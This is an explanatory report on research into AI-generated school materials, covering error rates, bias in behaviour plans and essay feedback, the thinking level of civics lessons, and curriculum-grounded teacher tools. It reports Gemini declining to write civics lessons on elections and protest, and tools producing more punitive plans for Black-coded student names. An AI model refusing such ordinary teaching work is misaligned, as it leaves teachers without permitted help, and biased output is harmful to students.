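Few studies count errors in K-12 materials from recent models. One that does is *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026), by the staff of Campus AI, a company whose app generates practice exercises from documents that students upload. Eight teachers of Advanced Placement courses (college-level courses in American high schools), with an average of 16 years of experience, reviewed 446 of these exercises. They rated 86.5% as good, 5.6% as confusing, 3.6% as having more than one valid answer, 2.2% as factually incorrect and 2.0% as irrelevant.

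The 2.2% rate probably leaves out some exercises that a teacher would count as errors. If a question has two valid answers and the key accepts only one, some students will lose marks for correct answers. Including those exercises raises the rate to 5.8%, or about 26 of the 446. The sample is also small, and about ten incorrect exercises out of 446 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 4%. The teachers did not always agree, either. Two of them rated the same 37 exercises, and both chose "good" for only 26.

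These exercises had also already passed a check by Campus AI's panel of models, which rejects about 36% of exercises. The rejected exercises don't necessarily contain factual errors, because the panel also looks for other faults and presumably rejects some good exercises. But a teacher using an ordinary chatbot has no such filter, so her error rate could be higher than the one Beauchesne and colleagues measured.

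Checking with AI also has limits. In the maths study, the three AI judges disagreed in 1,616 cases. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and overturned the majority's verdict in 26.2%. These were the hard cases, and the judges were small, cheap models, so the figure doesn't measure how well the best models check a quiz. The pool also included problems from a published curriculum, so not every fault in it came from a chatbot. Still, a teacher who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's quiz shouldn't assume that a pass means the quiz is correct.

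Tan and colleagues ran the same kind of check on comments about student essays. The disputes often involved comments that didn't account for something elsewhere in the essay. For example, a student might get a comment asking for evidence that already appears two paragraphs later. Such a comment will seem sensible to a teacher who reads it without the essay.

Of these counts, the highest error rate was for feedback, although it was not measured in schools. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on answers to statistics exams and found at least one error in 7% of the feedback. About 3% of the feedback on correct answers had an error, compared with about 11% of the feedback on incorrect answers. This makes sense, because confirming a right answer is easier than explaining what went wrong in a bad one, but it means that errors are more common in feedback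 to the students who most need it to be accurate.

Tutors in the UK trial flagged factual errors in only 5 of LearnLM's 3,617 messages (0.1%), and one of those was a stray Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence. This rate is encouraging for tutoring but almost certainly underestimates the error rate in worksheets. A tutoring message is often just a sentence of praise and a question, such as asking a student how she got her answer, so it contains little that could be false. A 20-question quiz has 20 questions and 20 answers, any of which could be wrong.

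### What a small error rate does to a quiz

Even a low error rate per question adds up over a whole quiz. Suppose each question in a 20-question quiz has a 2% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are free of errors is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the quiz has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. If the rate were 5%, that chance would rise to 64%.

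| Assumed chance of error per question | 10 questions | 20 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

Nobody has measured these rates for teachers' own quizzes. The 2% and 5% figures are illustrative, though they happen to be close to the 2.2% and 5.8% from the Campus AI exercises.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In the statistics study, the feedback on 13 of the 38 exam tasks had no errors, so all the errors were in the other 25. Errors in quizzes probably cluster too, because a chatbot's mistake about a topic may make several questions wrong in the same way. For a given error rate, clustering means that fewer quizzes contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. At an assumed 2% error rate, a 20-question quiz contains 0.4 errors on average. If errors always came four at a time, only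 one quiz in ten would have any. A teacher still couldn't tell which quizzes had errors without checking them, and whether teachers do catch such errors is a separate question.

### Common Sense Media's assessments

Common Sense Media's August 2025 assessment covered teacher assistant tools, which are products built on a language model for teachers' tasks. The organisation's staff tested Gemini in Google Classroom, MagicSchool, Curipod and the teacher's version of Khanmigo for effectiveness, safety and bias, and rated the whole category "Moderate Risk". The rating is a judgement of how likely harm is and how serious it would be, not a count of errors, so a rare but damaging fault can count for as much as a common trivial one.

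Some of the tools' faults were easy to see, such as activities that relied on harmful stereotypes, misinformation presented as fact and sanitised versions of historical events. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* calls the tools "invisible influencers" because one-sided content can reach students without anyone deciding to teach it. Many platforms also make it very easy to send material to a class without reviewing it. The testers worried most about new teachers, who may lack the experience to recognise a bad suggestion.

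The strongest warning is about individualized education programs (IEPs), the legal documents that set out the support an American student with a disability will get. Three of the four tools could write an IEP, but according to Torney, the results looked misleadingly polished. A proper IEP draws on information from many sources over a long period, while the tool has only what the teacher typed. Common Sense Media advises schools not to use AI at all for IEPs or behaviour plans. It is much more supportive of teachers using the tools to adapt good materials they already have.

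The assessment of Gemini K–12, last updated on 9 January 2026, gave a worse overall rating, "High". Much of that rating is unrelated to lesson planning. The testers used both student and teacher features, and their most serious findings concern students who talk to the chatbot about their mental health. The product got "Moderate" for fairness and "Low", the best of these ratings, for the use of data. The organisation concludes that, for now, use by teachers makes more sense than use by students, provided that teachers carefully review the chatbot's output.

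The teacher features also had problems. When a tester asked for fifth-grade fraction problems with an African context, Gemini set every problem in a village. It wrote a lesson on the California missions mostly from the Spanish colonisers' point of view, with too little about Indigenous people's experiences. An image of Indigenous people showed them playing drums around a fire. Yet Gemini's responses thoughtfully challenged obvious stereotypes when testers raised them directly. A teacher who checks only the answers to the fraction problems could easily miss the stereotyped setting, because the arithmetic may all have been correct.

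Gemini also drafted documents with legal consequences, including a notice moving a student from a public to a non-public setting, without the information such a decision requires. It did not indicate that anything was missing, and the testers found the same problem with lesson plans and grades. The assessment does not include a response from Google.

### Bias in behaviour plans

Some bias becomes visible only when documents are compared. For the 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media's researchers wrote a prompt asking for a behaviour plan for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it in MagicSchool and in Gemini, changing only the student's name, 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with white people and 50 times with names they tend to associate with Black people. Half of each set were boys' names and half were girls' names.

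The AI-generated behaviour plans were more punitive overall for students with Black-coded names and more supportive for those with white-coded names. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* gives examples from Gemini. Annie's plan recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression, while Lakeesha's recommended "immediate" responses. Kareem's plan included defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

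Torney said that the plans for Black-coded names had looked pretty good one at a time. He saw the pattern only when he compared the whole sets. A teacher writing a plan for one student has nothing to compare it with, so even a careful teacher would probably approve it.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not replicate the result, but Google switched off the Google Classroom shortcut for generating behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names, and that it was working with Common Sense Media to improve its detection of bias.

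It is hard to say who is right. A chatbot's output varies from run to run, so a company that tried a handful of names could miss a real difference, and a company that had changed its model since the test might find none. But neither Chalkbeat nor Prothero gives a number for how much more often the punitive advice appeared, and three quoted plans aren't enough to measure the difference. The result is plausible, partly because American schools already suspend Black students more often than white ones and the training text will reflect that, but it comes from one test of two products from 2025. Teachers can leave the student's name out of the prompt as a precaution, since including it doesn't improve the behaviour plan.

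### Bias in feedback on writing

The evidence about feedback on essays is stronger. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models act as an English teacher and comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half were about a landform on Mars that looks like a face. They then repeated the request with one added sentence about the student, for example that the student was Black, white or unmotivated, or had a learning disability. Since the essay stayed the same, any systematic difference in the comments had to come from the added sentence.

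The researchers compared how often each word appeared in the two sets of comments. They kept words whose frequencies differed more than chance would explain, then read the comments to see how the models had used them. Feedback for students described by race, language or disability often contained more praise and less substantive criticism, and tended to be written as if their ability was limited. Earlier research had found both patterns in human teachers, particularly white teachers commenting on the work of minority students.

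Extra praise can do harm when it replaces criticism, because a student can't fix a weak argument that nobody has pointed out. Teachers do want some adaptation. A teacher who mentions that a student is learning English may be hoping for simpler wording or fewer comments on spelling. But the feedback may also set lower expectations, and the teacher won't have a version written without that detail to compare it with.

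The size of the problem today is uncertain because the study tested models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) and measured the wording of the comments, not what students did with them. The results were also less stable for race and gender than for achievement and motivation. For identity labels, 24% to 38% of the most distinctive words were the same across the two essay topics, compared with 63% to 72% for labels about learning needs and motivation, although many of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

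Bias may affect grades as well as comments. Chalkbeat mentions a separate study in which AI tools gave lower scores to essays by Black students than to those by Asian students, reproducing an existing bias in essay grading.

Teachers may well paste an essay with a student's name at the top into a chatbot, though most would not type "The student is Black." Tan, Phalen and Demszky also tested names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, and found that names alone had smaller, less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. Deleting the name should therefore help a little, but it may not remove the effect entirely, because other researchers have found that language models can infer a student's identity from the essay itself.

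## How much thinking generated lessons ask of students

A lesson without errors can still require little more than recall from students. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 310 civics lessons that chatbots wrote for American eighth-graders (about age 13). Only one in ten activities required higher-order thinking (analysis, evaluation or creation).

Other results seem much more favorable to chatbots. Ten specialists in teacher education mostly preferred ChatGPT's lessons to those of student teachers, and a panel of science teachers in England ranked materials prepared with and without ChatGPT about equally. These findings can all be right, because the researchers compared the chatbots' work with different things and used different standards for a good lesson.

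### The Massachusetts civics lessons

In August 2024, Trust and colleagues asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot for lesson plans on each of Massachusetts' 53 eighth-grade civics standards, which cover topics from the Constitution to news literacy. To make their prompts realistic, they first asked ten local history teachers what they would type. Most of the teachers wrote one broad sentence, so the researchers' first prompt was just "Write a lesson plan for" and the name of the standard, such as the Articles of Confederation and Shays' Rebellion. Their second prompt asked for a "highly interactive" lesson. They kept the first reply each time because only two of the ten teachers had said they would ask for a revision. Gemini declined to write some of the plans, including ones on elections and political protest, which left 310 plans instead of 318.

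The plans contained 2,230 activities, or about seven each. The researchers assigned each activity one level of Bloom's taxonomy and ignored the chatbot's own verb when it didn't fit. Many activities told students to "analyze" something they would only need to explain. When a section offered several options, the researchers coded the most demanding one, which could only make the plans look more demanding than they were.

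| Level | In class | Homework and extension | All | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1,002 | 8 | 1,010 | 45% |
| Understand | 378 | 84 | 462 | 21% |
| Apply | 412 | 133 | 545 | 24% |
| Analyze | 72 | 13 | 85 | 4% |
| Evaluate | 30 | 1 | 31 | 1% |
| Create | 38 | 60 | 98 | 4% |

(The published counts add up to 2,231, one too many.)

Typical Remember activities were a presentation by the teacher and an opening question about what students already knew about elections. Writing a short reflection on checks and balances counted as Understand, and playing an assigned role in a mock protest counted as Apply. One Gemini lesson had students use primary sources to judge how much Native Americans had influenced the creation of the US government, which counted as Evaluate.

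The demanding activities were often outside the lesson itself. About 25% of the homework and extension activities called for higher-order thinking, compared with 7% of the activities in class. Gemini had the highest overall share of higher-order activities, at 17%, compared with 7% for ChatGPT and 6% for Copilot. But nearly half of Gemini's were in the "extension" section, a list of extras at the end of the plan that a teacher short of time will probably drop first. Fifteen of Gemini's plans also contained the same suggestion, that students create a hypothetical scenario and analyse it.

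Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference to the level of thinking. In Gemini's plans, the share of Remember activities fell from 61% to 43%, but Understand and Apply activities mostly took their place, and Create activities went from 9% to 8%. Copilot's plans hardly changed. An interactive lesson can have students move around, play roles and talk in groups without requiring them to judge anything.

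### Whose experiences the lessons included

Trust and colleagues also coded the activities on a scale by James Banks, an American scholar of multicultural education. Banks distinguishes four levels:

- *Contributions*: the lesson mentions notable people or holidays, such as Martin Luther King Jr. Day.
- *Additive*: it includes material about other groups but leaves the main story as it was.
- *Transformation*: students learn how those groups themselves experienced the events.
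- *Social action*: students do something about a social problem.

The researchers found no multicultural content in 94% of the activities. Of the 142 activities their table lists as having some, 137 were additive, four were contributions, one was transformation and none reached social action.

The results are somewhat better when counted by lesson instead of by activity. Klein (2025), in *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans*, reports that 23% to 27% of each chatbot's lessons included at least one such activity. Torrey Trust told Klein that even these figures may be too generous, because almost all of the activities came from lessons on standards that are already about diverse groups. One ChatGPT plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability named no activist for women's or disabled people's rights and left out the Americans with Disabilities Act.

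The absence of social action is weaker evidence against the chatbots than the omission of the main disability rights law from a lesson on disability rights. Almost anyone would consider that omission a gap, whereas Banks's scale assumes that a good education leads students to act on social problems, an aim not every teacher or state shares. The two scales also overlap somewhat. To reach the transformation level, students usually have to compare accounts of the same event, which is also analysis, so a plan that presents only one account will tend to score low on both.

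The same civics lessons made little use of technology. According to Klein, 16% of Copilot's plans, 11% of ChatGPT's and 1% of Gemini's used any educational technology, often a video or a PowerPoint presentation. *Innovation or Imitation?*, a conference paper from April 2026, coded this use with PICRAT, a framework that classifies whether students use technology passively, interactively or creatively, and whether it replaces, amplifies or transforms what the class would have done anyway. The uses in the chatbots' plans were limited and teacher-centred.

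For the same paper, the researchers collected 112 more plans from teacher assistant tools, including MagicSchool, Brisk, Eduaide and Padlet's assistant, for 19 of the 53 standards. This comparison could be useful because the companies that make these tools can add their own teaching instructions to whatever the teacher types. But the analysis was still under way in April and the abstract gives no results for these plans, so it remains unknown whether the specialised tools ask more of students than a plain chatbot.

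### Lessons that specialists preferred

In *Bots and Beginners*, Kessner and Kaka (2025) expected chatbots to do badly but found the opposite. They gave ten experienced social studies teacher educators six high-school lesson plans without saying who or what had written them. Student teachers in the last semester of their degree had written three of the plans, and ChatGPT had written the other three for the same standards and topics: gay rights, civics and the Civil Rights Movement. The educators scored each plan for clarity, objectives, activities, inquiry and critical thinking, and whether the assessment matched the objectives.

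ChatGPT's plans scored higher on nearly every dimension. They were clearer and better organised, and many raters said they would rather teach from them.

The two articles on this study describe its results for inquiry differently. The abstract of *Bots and Beginners* reports that ChatGPT's plans did better on inquiry. *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?*, Kessner and Kaka's article for teachers, reports that the student teachers' plans more often had the richer inquiry. The accounts probably differ because the scores and the written comments measured different things. ChatGPT reliably included an inquiry activity, which earned points, but raters often called it surface-level or formulaic. The student teachers were inconsistent, but when one built a lesson around primary sources and a hard question, it went deeper than anything in ChatGPT's plans.

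Six plans are too few to be representative, even if ten raters can give a fairly stable opinion of them. One unusually weak student teacher would have lowered the human average noticeably. In contrast, according to *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), teachers in a study of music lessons by Cooper (2024) gave the human plans higher scores, though they struggled to tell them from the AI plans.

### The blind panel in England

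The English evidence comes from a 2024 randomised trial of ChatGPT with science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds. Its main purpose was to measure preparation time, but the researchers also collected lesson materials from both groups of teachers. Five science teachers judged the materials without knowing which group they came from.

In their study plan, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Aston and colleagues set out how the lessons would be judged. Two judges would separately score each lesson's materials out of five on each of four criteria: clarity, how well the activities engaged students and checked their understanding, suitability for the class, and the quality and accuracy of the science. The whole panel would then meet to discuss the scores and rank the lessons from best to worst. A statistician would test whether one group's ranks tended to be higher than the other's.

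*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that the quality of lesson materials differed when teachers used ChatGPT. Of the 69 teachers who answered a survey at the end, 52% thought the quality of their materials was about the same with ChatGPT, 26% thought it was higher and 22% slightly lower, according to *History with HAL 9000*, a blog post by Miller, the director of a school research centre in Bradford.

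The panel's result is weaker than it sounds. The study plan called for 20 lessons from each group, but the panel got only 15. With so few lessons, a test like this will usually detect a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, meaning that the average lesson in the better group beats roughly five in six lessons in the other. The panel could easily have missed a moderate loss of quality. Teachers also chose which lessons to submit, and Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, say that teachers probably sent the ones they were happiest with. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a summary by one of the trial's funders, concludes that teachers could save time without reducing the quality of their lessons. That may be true, but 30 lessons aren't enough to establish it.

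The panel was also judging work that teachers had checked and adapted, not ChatGPT's output alone. Most of the teachers had used ChatGPT for only one or two activities in a lesson, such as a quiz. Many science departments already had slides and worksheets for every lesson, so much of what the panel saw may have come from those. Miller reasonably suggests that ChatGPT helped with parts of the planning and that the lessons teachers made with its help seemed just as good.

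### How the findings fit together

| Source | What people judged | Compared with | What counted as quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and colleagues | First replies to one-sentence prompts | A fixed scale | Level of thinking, multicultural content |
| Kessner and Kaka | Three ChatGPT lessons | Three lessons by student teachers | Clarity, objectives, activities, assessment, inquiry |
| Roy and colleagues | Materials that teachers had checked and adapted | Materials that teachers made without AI | Clarity, engagement, suitability, accuracy |

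Suppose a student teacher and ChatGPT each plan a lesson on the three branches of government, and both plans consist of a presentation, a matching exercise and a quiz. The student teacher's objective is vague, and her quiz covers something she didn't teach. ChatGPT's plan has a clear objective, a time for each part and a quiz that matches the lesson. A teacher educator will rightly prefer ChatGPT's plan, but both plans stay at the lower levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Now suppose an experienced teacher takes only the quiz from ChatGPT, fixes two questions and adds it to her department's lesson. A panel comparing her lesson with a colleague's will see very little difference, because most of her lesson is the department's work.

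The civics study's most important limitation is that it has no human comparison. Nobody coded 310 lessons by Massachusetts teachers in the same way, so the 10% could be below, equal to or above what students normally get. Trust and colleagues cite research in which first-year teachers often wrote objectives at the lowest level of the taxonomy, and other studies that found that the lessons teachers buy online are of low to moderate quality. A chatbot's plan may therefore require little thinking from students and still be no worse than the plan it replaces. It is more likely to be a loss for a class whose teacher would otherwise have planned a good discussion.

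### Newer models and longer prompts

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the civics study on 2026 models. The closest thing to a replication is *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, which examined physics plans from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models. About 76% of the learning objectives were at the Remember and Understand levels, and 17% were higher-order. The higher-order share was 29% for Claude, 26% for DeepSeek, 21% for ChatGPT, 10% for Grok and zero for Gemini, so the paper's description of higher-order verbs as "extremely rare" doesn't fit every model.

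These numbers suggest that newer models still lean towards recall, perhaps less strongly than the old ones did. They can't settle the matter. There were only three plans per model, all on the electromagnetic spectrum, and a program coded the objectives by their verbs. The program counted "compare" as Understand, while Trust and colleagues treated comparing and contrasting as analysis. An objective can also promise more or less than the activities deliver. (The paper dates the plans to June 2025, before GPT-5 was available, so at least one detail in it is wrong.)

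*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, September 2026), a much larger evaluation, had 51 expert tutors compare pairs of AI-generated study plans for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The tutors clearly preferred some current models' plans to those of others, and Anthropic's Opus models did especially well. However, they judged whether a plan covered relevant concepts, grouped and prioritised them sensibly, divided the time well and taught test-taking strategies, and a plan made up only of drills could meet all of these criteria.

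The objection about short prompts is fairer for some teachers than for others. Users of the Colleague AI platform often refined their drafts, but Poet and Aston found that teachers in the English trial rarely refined their prompts.

Longer prompts help only if they ask for the right thing. In a study described in the physics paper, Dornburg and Davin gave ChatGPT five increasingly specific prompts for foreign-language lessons. The later plans were more complete, but their activities did not become gradually more demanding. *Mixed-Method Analysis of Preservice Teachers’ Evaluation of AI-Generated Social Justice Lesson Plans* also warns against assuming that a more detailed prompt will produce a better plan.

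Naming the kind of thinking in the prompt seems to work better. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026) compared prompts based on several frameworks and found that those built on Bloom's Evaluate level, or on divergent questions, which have many possible answers, were more effective at producing higher-order questions. Trust and her co-author Robert Maloy also suggested to Klein that teachers explicitly ask for the highest levels of the taxonomy. But they would rather have teachers start from their own ideas and ask a chatbot for, say, ten ways to teach Shays' Rebellion or 15 improvements to an existing plan.

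### Counting activities

The civics study counted a five-minute warm-up the same as a half-hour debate, which can make a good lesson look poor. Almost any lesson has to introduce its topic and give students some information. If every plan needed two Remember activities to do this, that would justify 620 of the 1,010 Remember activities, but not the other 390.

The 310 plans had a total of 140 higher-order activities in class, so at least 170 of the plans, more than half, had none.

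Some of the codes are debatable. Trust and colleagues coded a debate about a civil rights issue as Apply because the teacher assigned the issue, but another coder might have chosen Evaluate. They also coded a list of extension tasks as Analyze, although it included a persuasive essay for or against a British influence on American government, and their own definition of Evaluate includes justifying a stand. They settled disagreements by discussion and didn't report how often they had agreed beforehand. Still, counting every Apply activity as higher-order would raise the share only to about 34%.

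Students also need recall, because they can't judge whether the Articles of Confederation failed without knowing what the Articles said. Some activities below Analyze go beyond rote learning. Mayer ties only the Remember level purely to retention, and 55% of the civics activities were above it. No one has established the right share of higher-order activities, and 10% might be reasonable in a lesson that introduces new material. It is harder to defend as the average over all 53 standards, because at some point in a civics course, students should have to use what they know to form their own judgments.

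### Rewriting one activity

In a made-up example that fits the pattern in the study, a chatbot given the researchers' one-sentence prompt might suggest that the teacher show slides about the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States. The slides would explain that the Articles gave Congress no power to tax, and that in 1786 and 1787 indebted farmers in western Massachusetts rose up against taxes and the courts that enforced debts, in what became known as Shays' Rebellion. Students would then fill in a chart with three weaknesses of the Articles and one sentence about the rebellion. This activity is at the Remember level because every answer is on the slides.

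A teacher who wants students to weigh evidence could write this instead:

"Write a 50-minute Grade 8 lesson on whether Shays' Rebellion showed that the Articles of Confederation had to be replaced. Use only the four sources pasted below. Spend the first ten minutes on the facts students need. Then have pairs decide which answer each source supports, how strongly, and what its writer stood to gain or lose. At the end, each student writes a paragraph that takes a position and responds to the best evidence against it. Do not suggest an answer anywhere in the student materials."

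The four sources could be a farmers' petition about taxes and debt; an alarmed letter to George Washington from Henry Knox, who was in charge of the Confederation's army; a much calmer letter from Thomas Jefferson in Paris; and a short account of how Massachusetts put down the rebellion with a militia that Boston merchants helped pay for. The militia account is the most useful because it supports both answers. One student can argue that the state coped without Congress, so the Articles didn't need replacing. Another can reply that a government that depends on merchants' money to keep order is too weak.

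Without the pasted sources, a chatbot may invent a quotation. The last sentence of the prompt matters because if the introduction tells students that the rebellion proved the Articles had failed, they can write the final paragraph from memory, which puts the activity back at the Remember level. The teacher can check for this by asking whether a student could finish the task by copying from the slides.

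The new lesson also takes more work. The teacher has to find the sources and shorten them, and 13-year-olds will struggle with eighteenth-century prose. A chatbot can simplify it, but she'll need to check that the new version keeps Jefferson's meaning. She also can't mark the paragraphs from a key, as she could with the charts, because two students may reach opposite conclusions and both argue well.

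## Tools that connect the chatbot to a curriculum

Some newer tools do automatically what the teacher did by hand when she pasted four sources on Shays' Rebellion into her prompt. They supply the model with trusted documents or data to draw on in its answer, which is called grounding. Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic launched in July 2026, can look up a state's standards before it drafts a lesson, and Aila, a tool from England, draws on a bank of existing lessons. Grounding should make misquoted standards rarer. There is much less evidence that it makes lessons better, partly because the makers don't seem to have published scores for the same model with and without the lookup.

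### From the request to the draft

Suppose a fifth-grade teacher asks a grounded chatbot for the fractions lesson. Her state uses the Common Core, a set of maths and English standards that most American states adopted. The work then goes through four steps:

1. *Request.* The teacher's message gives the grade, the state and the topic.
2. *Search.* Before starting the plan, the model produces a short command, such as one to find standard 5.NF.A.1, and another program runs it on a database. Tools that search documents usually split them into passages, represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request.
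3. *Insertion.* The program adds the matches to the model's input, next to the teacher's message. They might include the wording of the standard, which covers adding and subtracting fractions with unlike denominators, and the fourth-grade work on equivalent fractions that it builds on.
4. *Generation.* The model produces the plan one piece at a time, as usual, but the inserted text now affects the probabilities.

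Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it leaves the model unchanged. A model copies a standard from its input far more reliably than it reproduces one from training, especially when many similar versions exist. Learning Commons' *Academic standards alignment* gives the example of Ohio's third-grade fractions standard, which is worded differently from California's.

### Where grounding fails

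The search can return the wrong standard. The teacher in the first example taught seventh grade, but the Common Core covers adding fractions with unlike denominators in fifth grade. The nearest seventh-grade standard covers adding and subtracting rational numbers, including negative ones. A search limited to her grade could therefore lead to a worksheet with sums like −1/2 + 1/3 when she only wanted to reteach the basics. The mistake would be easy to miss because the plan would quote a real standard correctly. Most of the sample requests in Learning Commons' *Agent plugins* avoid this problem because the teacher types in the standard's code.

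The database can also have gaps. If it contains the standard but not the textbook the class uses, the model fills in the rest from its training.

Even a correct match may have little effect on the plan, because the inserted curriculum text makes some outputs more likely without ruling out others. If the matched curriculum teaches fractions on a number line, a model trained on thousands of lessons that use pizza slices may still use them in the plan.

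Sometimes the lookup doesn't happen. Learning Commons advises users to check that the connection works, because Claude can still produce a usable lesson from general knowledge without it. That lesson shouldn't cite curriculum materials that Claude never retrieved, but a busy teacher may not notice that a citation is missing. *TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a stricter system for generating science questions from textbooks. It withholds the questions when it finds too little evidence in the textbook, and otherwise shows the teacher where the material came from. Getting no questions is inconvenient the night before a lesson, but the teacher knows that the search failed.

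### Claude for Teachers

Learning Commons, the education arm of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, made the Knowledge Graph, the database behind Claude for Teachers. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2025) compared it to the data beneath an online map, with a location for every skill and routes between them. Claude can use it to look up a standard's official wording, the smaller skills that make up the standard, and the standards that come before and after it.

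Anthropic's announcement describes smaller skills beneath each standard in all 50 states. The list of datasets in Learning Commons' *Introduction* to the Knowledge Graph is more modest:

| Contents | Maths | English | Science and social studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official standards | K-12, all states | K-12, all states | K-12, all states |
| Smaller skills beneath them | K-12, Common Core and more than 40 state frameworks | Kindergarten to Grade 2, Common Core and 12 states | None listed |
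| Order in which standards build on each other | K-12, Common Core | None listed | None listed |
| Published curriculum | Illustrative Mathematics v.360 | None listed | None listed |

A fifth-grade maths teacher can therefore get all four kinds of information, while a history teacher gets little more than the wording of the standard. Anthropic also names OpenSciEd, a free science curriculum, among its sources. The written instructions for Claude have a section on OpenSciEd, but the list of datasets doesn't include it. When the instructions don't cover a curriculum, Claude uses general best practice instead, according to Learning Commons' *Introduction* to these instructions.

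The instructions, which the two organisations call "agent skills", tell the model how to use what it finds. Learning Commons describes the skills for planning and differentiation. A request for a lesson should produce a plan, a student worksheet and a list of behaviour for the teacher to watch for. Maths lessons need a central task and discussion among students, science lessons start from something puzzling in the natural world, and social studies lessons need a debatable question and sources that students can use as evidence.

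The planning instructions also require the plan to name a misconception, describe what a student who has it will do, explain the reasoning and suggest a response. They forbid vague warnings that "some students may struggle". Written plans usually leave out these details. In the fractions lesson, the plan could name whole-number bias, warn that students will write 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and suggest that the teacher ask whether 2/5 is more than 1/2.

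The differentiation instructions require three worksheets on the same standard, for students below, at and above grade level. Students who are behind get more help with the task instead of an easier task. Supports such as sentence starters and vocabulary notes appear on all three worksheets, so that using them doesn't single anyone out. If Claude follows the instructions, this is a sensible response to the worry that simplified materials keep struggling students behind.

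Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026) describes two more sets of instructions, added in August. One helps a teacher prepare for the key moments of an existing lesson, and the other writes short maths questions that show what students are thinking. Claude can also work on a schedule. In one example, it reads the class's exit tickets, with names removed, at 4 pm every school day and adapts the next day's plan.

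### ChatGPT for Teachers and Gemini

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025 as a general chatbot in an account meant for schools. *ChatGPT for Teachers* (2025) lists the then-current GPT-5.1 model, file uploads, web search, image generation, privacy protections for student data, and free access for verified American educators until June 2027. Government Technology adds that it could connect to Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. A teacher could upload her curriculum and base a lesson on it, but neither source lists a database of standards.

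Learning Commons announced after the launch of Claude for Teachers that OpenAI's K-12 Educator plugin now connects to the same Knowledge Graph. Users of ordinary Claude can add the connection for free, and users of ordinary ChatGPT can often add it too. The choice between the two companies' teacher versions therefore depends less on the standards data than on the models, the instructions and the school's privacy rules.

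Google's school version of Gemini adds ready-made tasks to Google Classroom, where many teachers already post assignments. This saves some copying and pasting, but it doesn't by itself base a lesson on a curriculum.

### Alignment and good teaching

A lesson is aligned with a standard if it teaches what the standard requires. Alignment matters because even a well-designed lesson on the wrong topic won't help students much, but the standard doesn't determine how the topic is taught. For example, two lessons on adding fractions can both quote 5.NF.A.1 in full and contain no errors. In one, students copy a procedure and do 14 sums. In the other, they first decide whether 2/5 can be the answer to 1/2 + 1/3, and then work out why they need a common denominator.

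Material can also meet a standard without fitting the curriculum a class uses. Learning Commons gives the example of a fractions worksheet that is correct but doesn't use the diagram, vocabulary or order of ideas that "lesson 7 of unit 4 already established". Students who have spent two weeks on number lines may have to work out an unfamiliar diagram before they can start on the fractions. In Ausubel's terms, the worksheet doesn't connect to what they already know. A chatbot that can look up the curriculum could help, but only if its database covers the one the class uses.

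### Tests of grounded tools

The makers of these tools say grounding chatbots in a curriculum improves lessons. In *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026), Learning Commons' president, Sandra Liu Huang, cites internal research in which language models were more useful with the Knowledge Graph. Without it, she says, "AI is guessing on those connections versus knowing." Her claim is plausible for the wording of standards and the order of maths topics, but she gives no figures.

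In the published method for checking the lessons, an AI model marks each lesson pass or fail on criteria covering teaching, rigour, format and the chatbot's reply. According to Learning Commons' *Evaluating outputs*, a partly met criterion counts as a fail, and the chatbot's claim to have included material doesn't count unless the material is in the documents. Marking each criterion separately lets developers see whether a change that improved one thing made another worse.

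Even if the makers published the scores, they would be weak evidence that grounding helps students. The same organisations wrote the instructions and the criteria, so a high score partly reflects how well the model followed its instructions. For example, one criterion requires the lesson to quote the standard word for word. A model that has just looked up the standard will usually pass, while one without the lookup will often fail, regardless of how good either lesson is for students. *SciEval* (2026) describes a wider gap in the research: most recent studies of language models and lesson plans are about producing plans, and the available datasets contain few bad or borderline plans for training an automatic judge.

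Learning Commons also offers "evaluators", programs that score a finished text on qualities such as vocabulary and grade level. Learning Commons says in its *FAQ* that it checked them against expert-rated texts, which is a better basis than an AI judge alone. The evaluators cover reading texts and feedback, so they can't rate a whole lesson. Learning Commons warns that its grade-level evaluator may be less accurate with models or settings other than those used to develop it.

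These tools can still find real problems. MagicSchool used a Learning Commons readability rubric to recheck an earlier analysis of its own materials, running each prompt several times. The recheck confirmed that the reading level varied and that science for younger students was the hardest case.

### Aila in England

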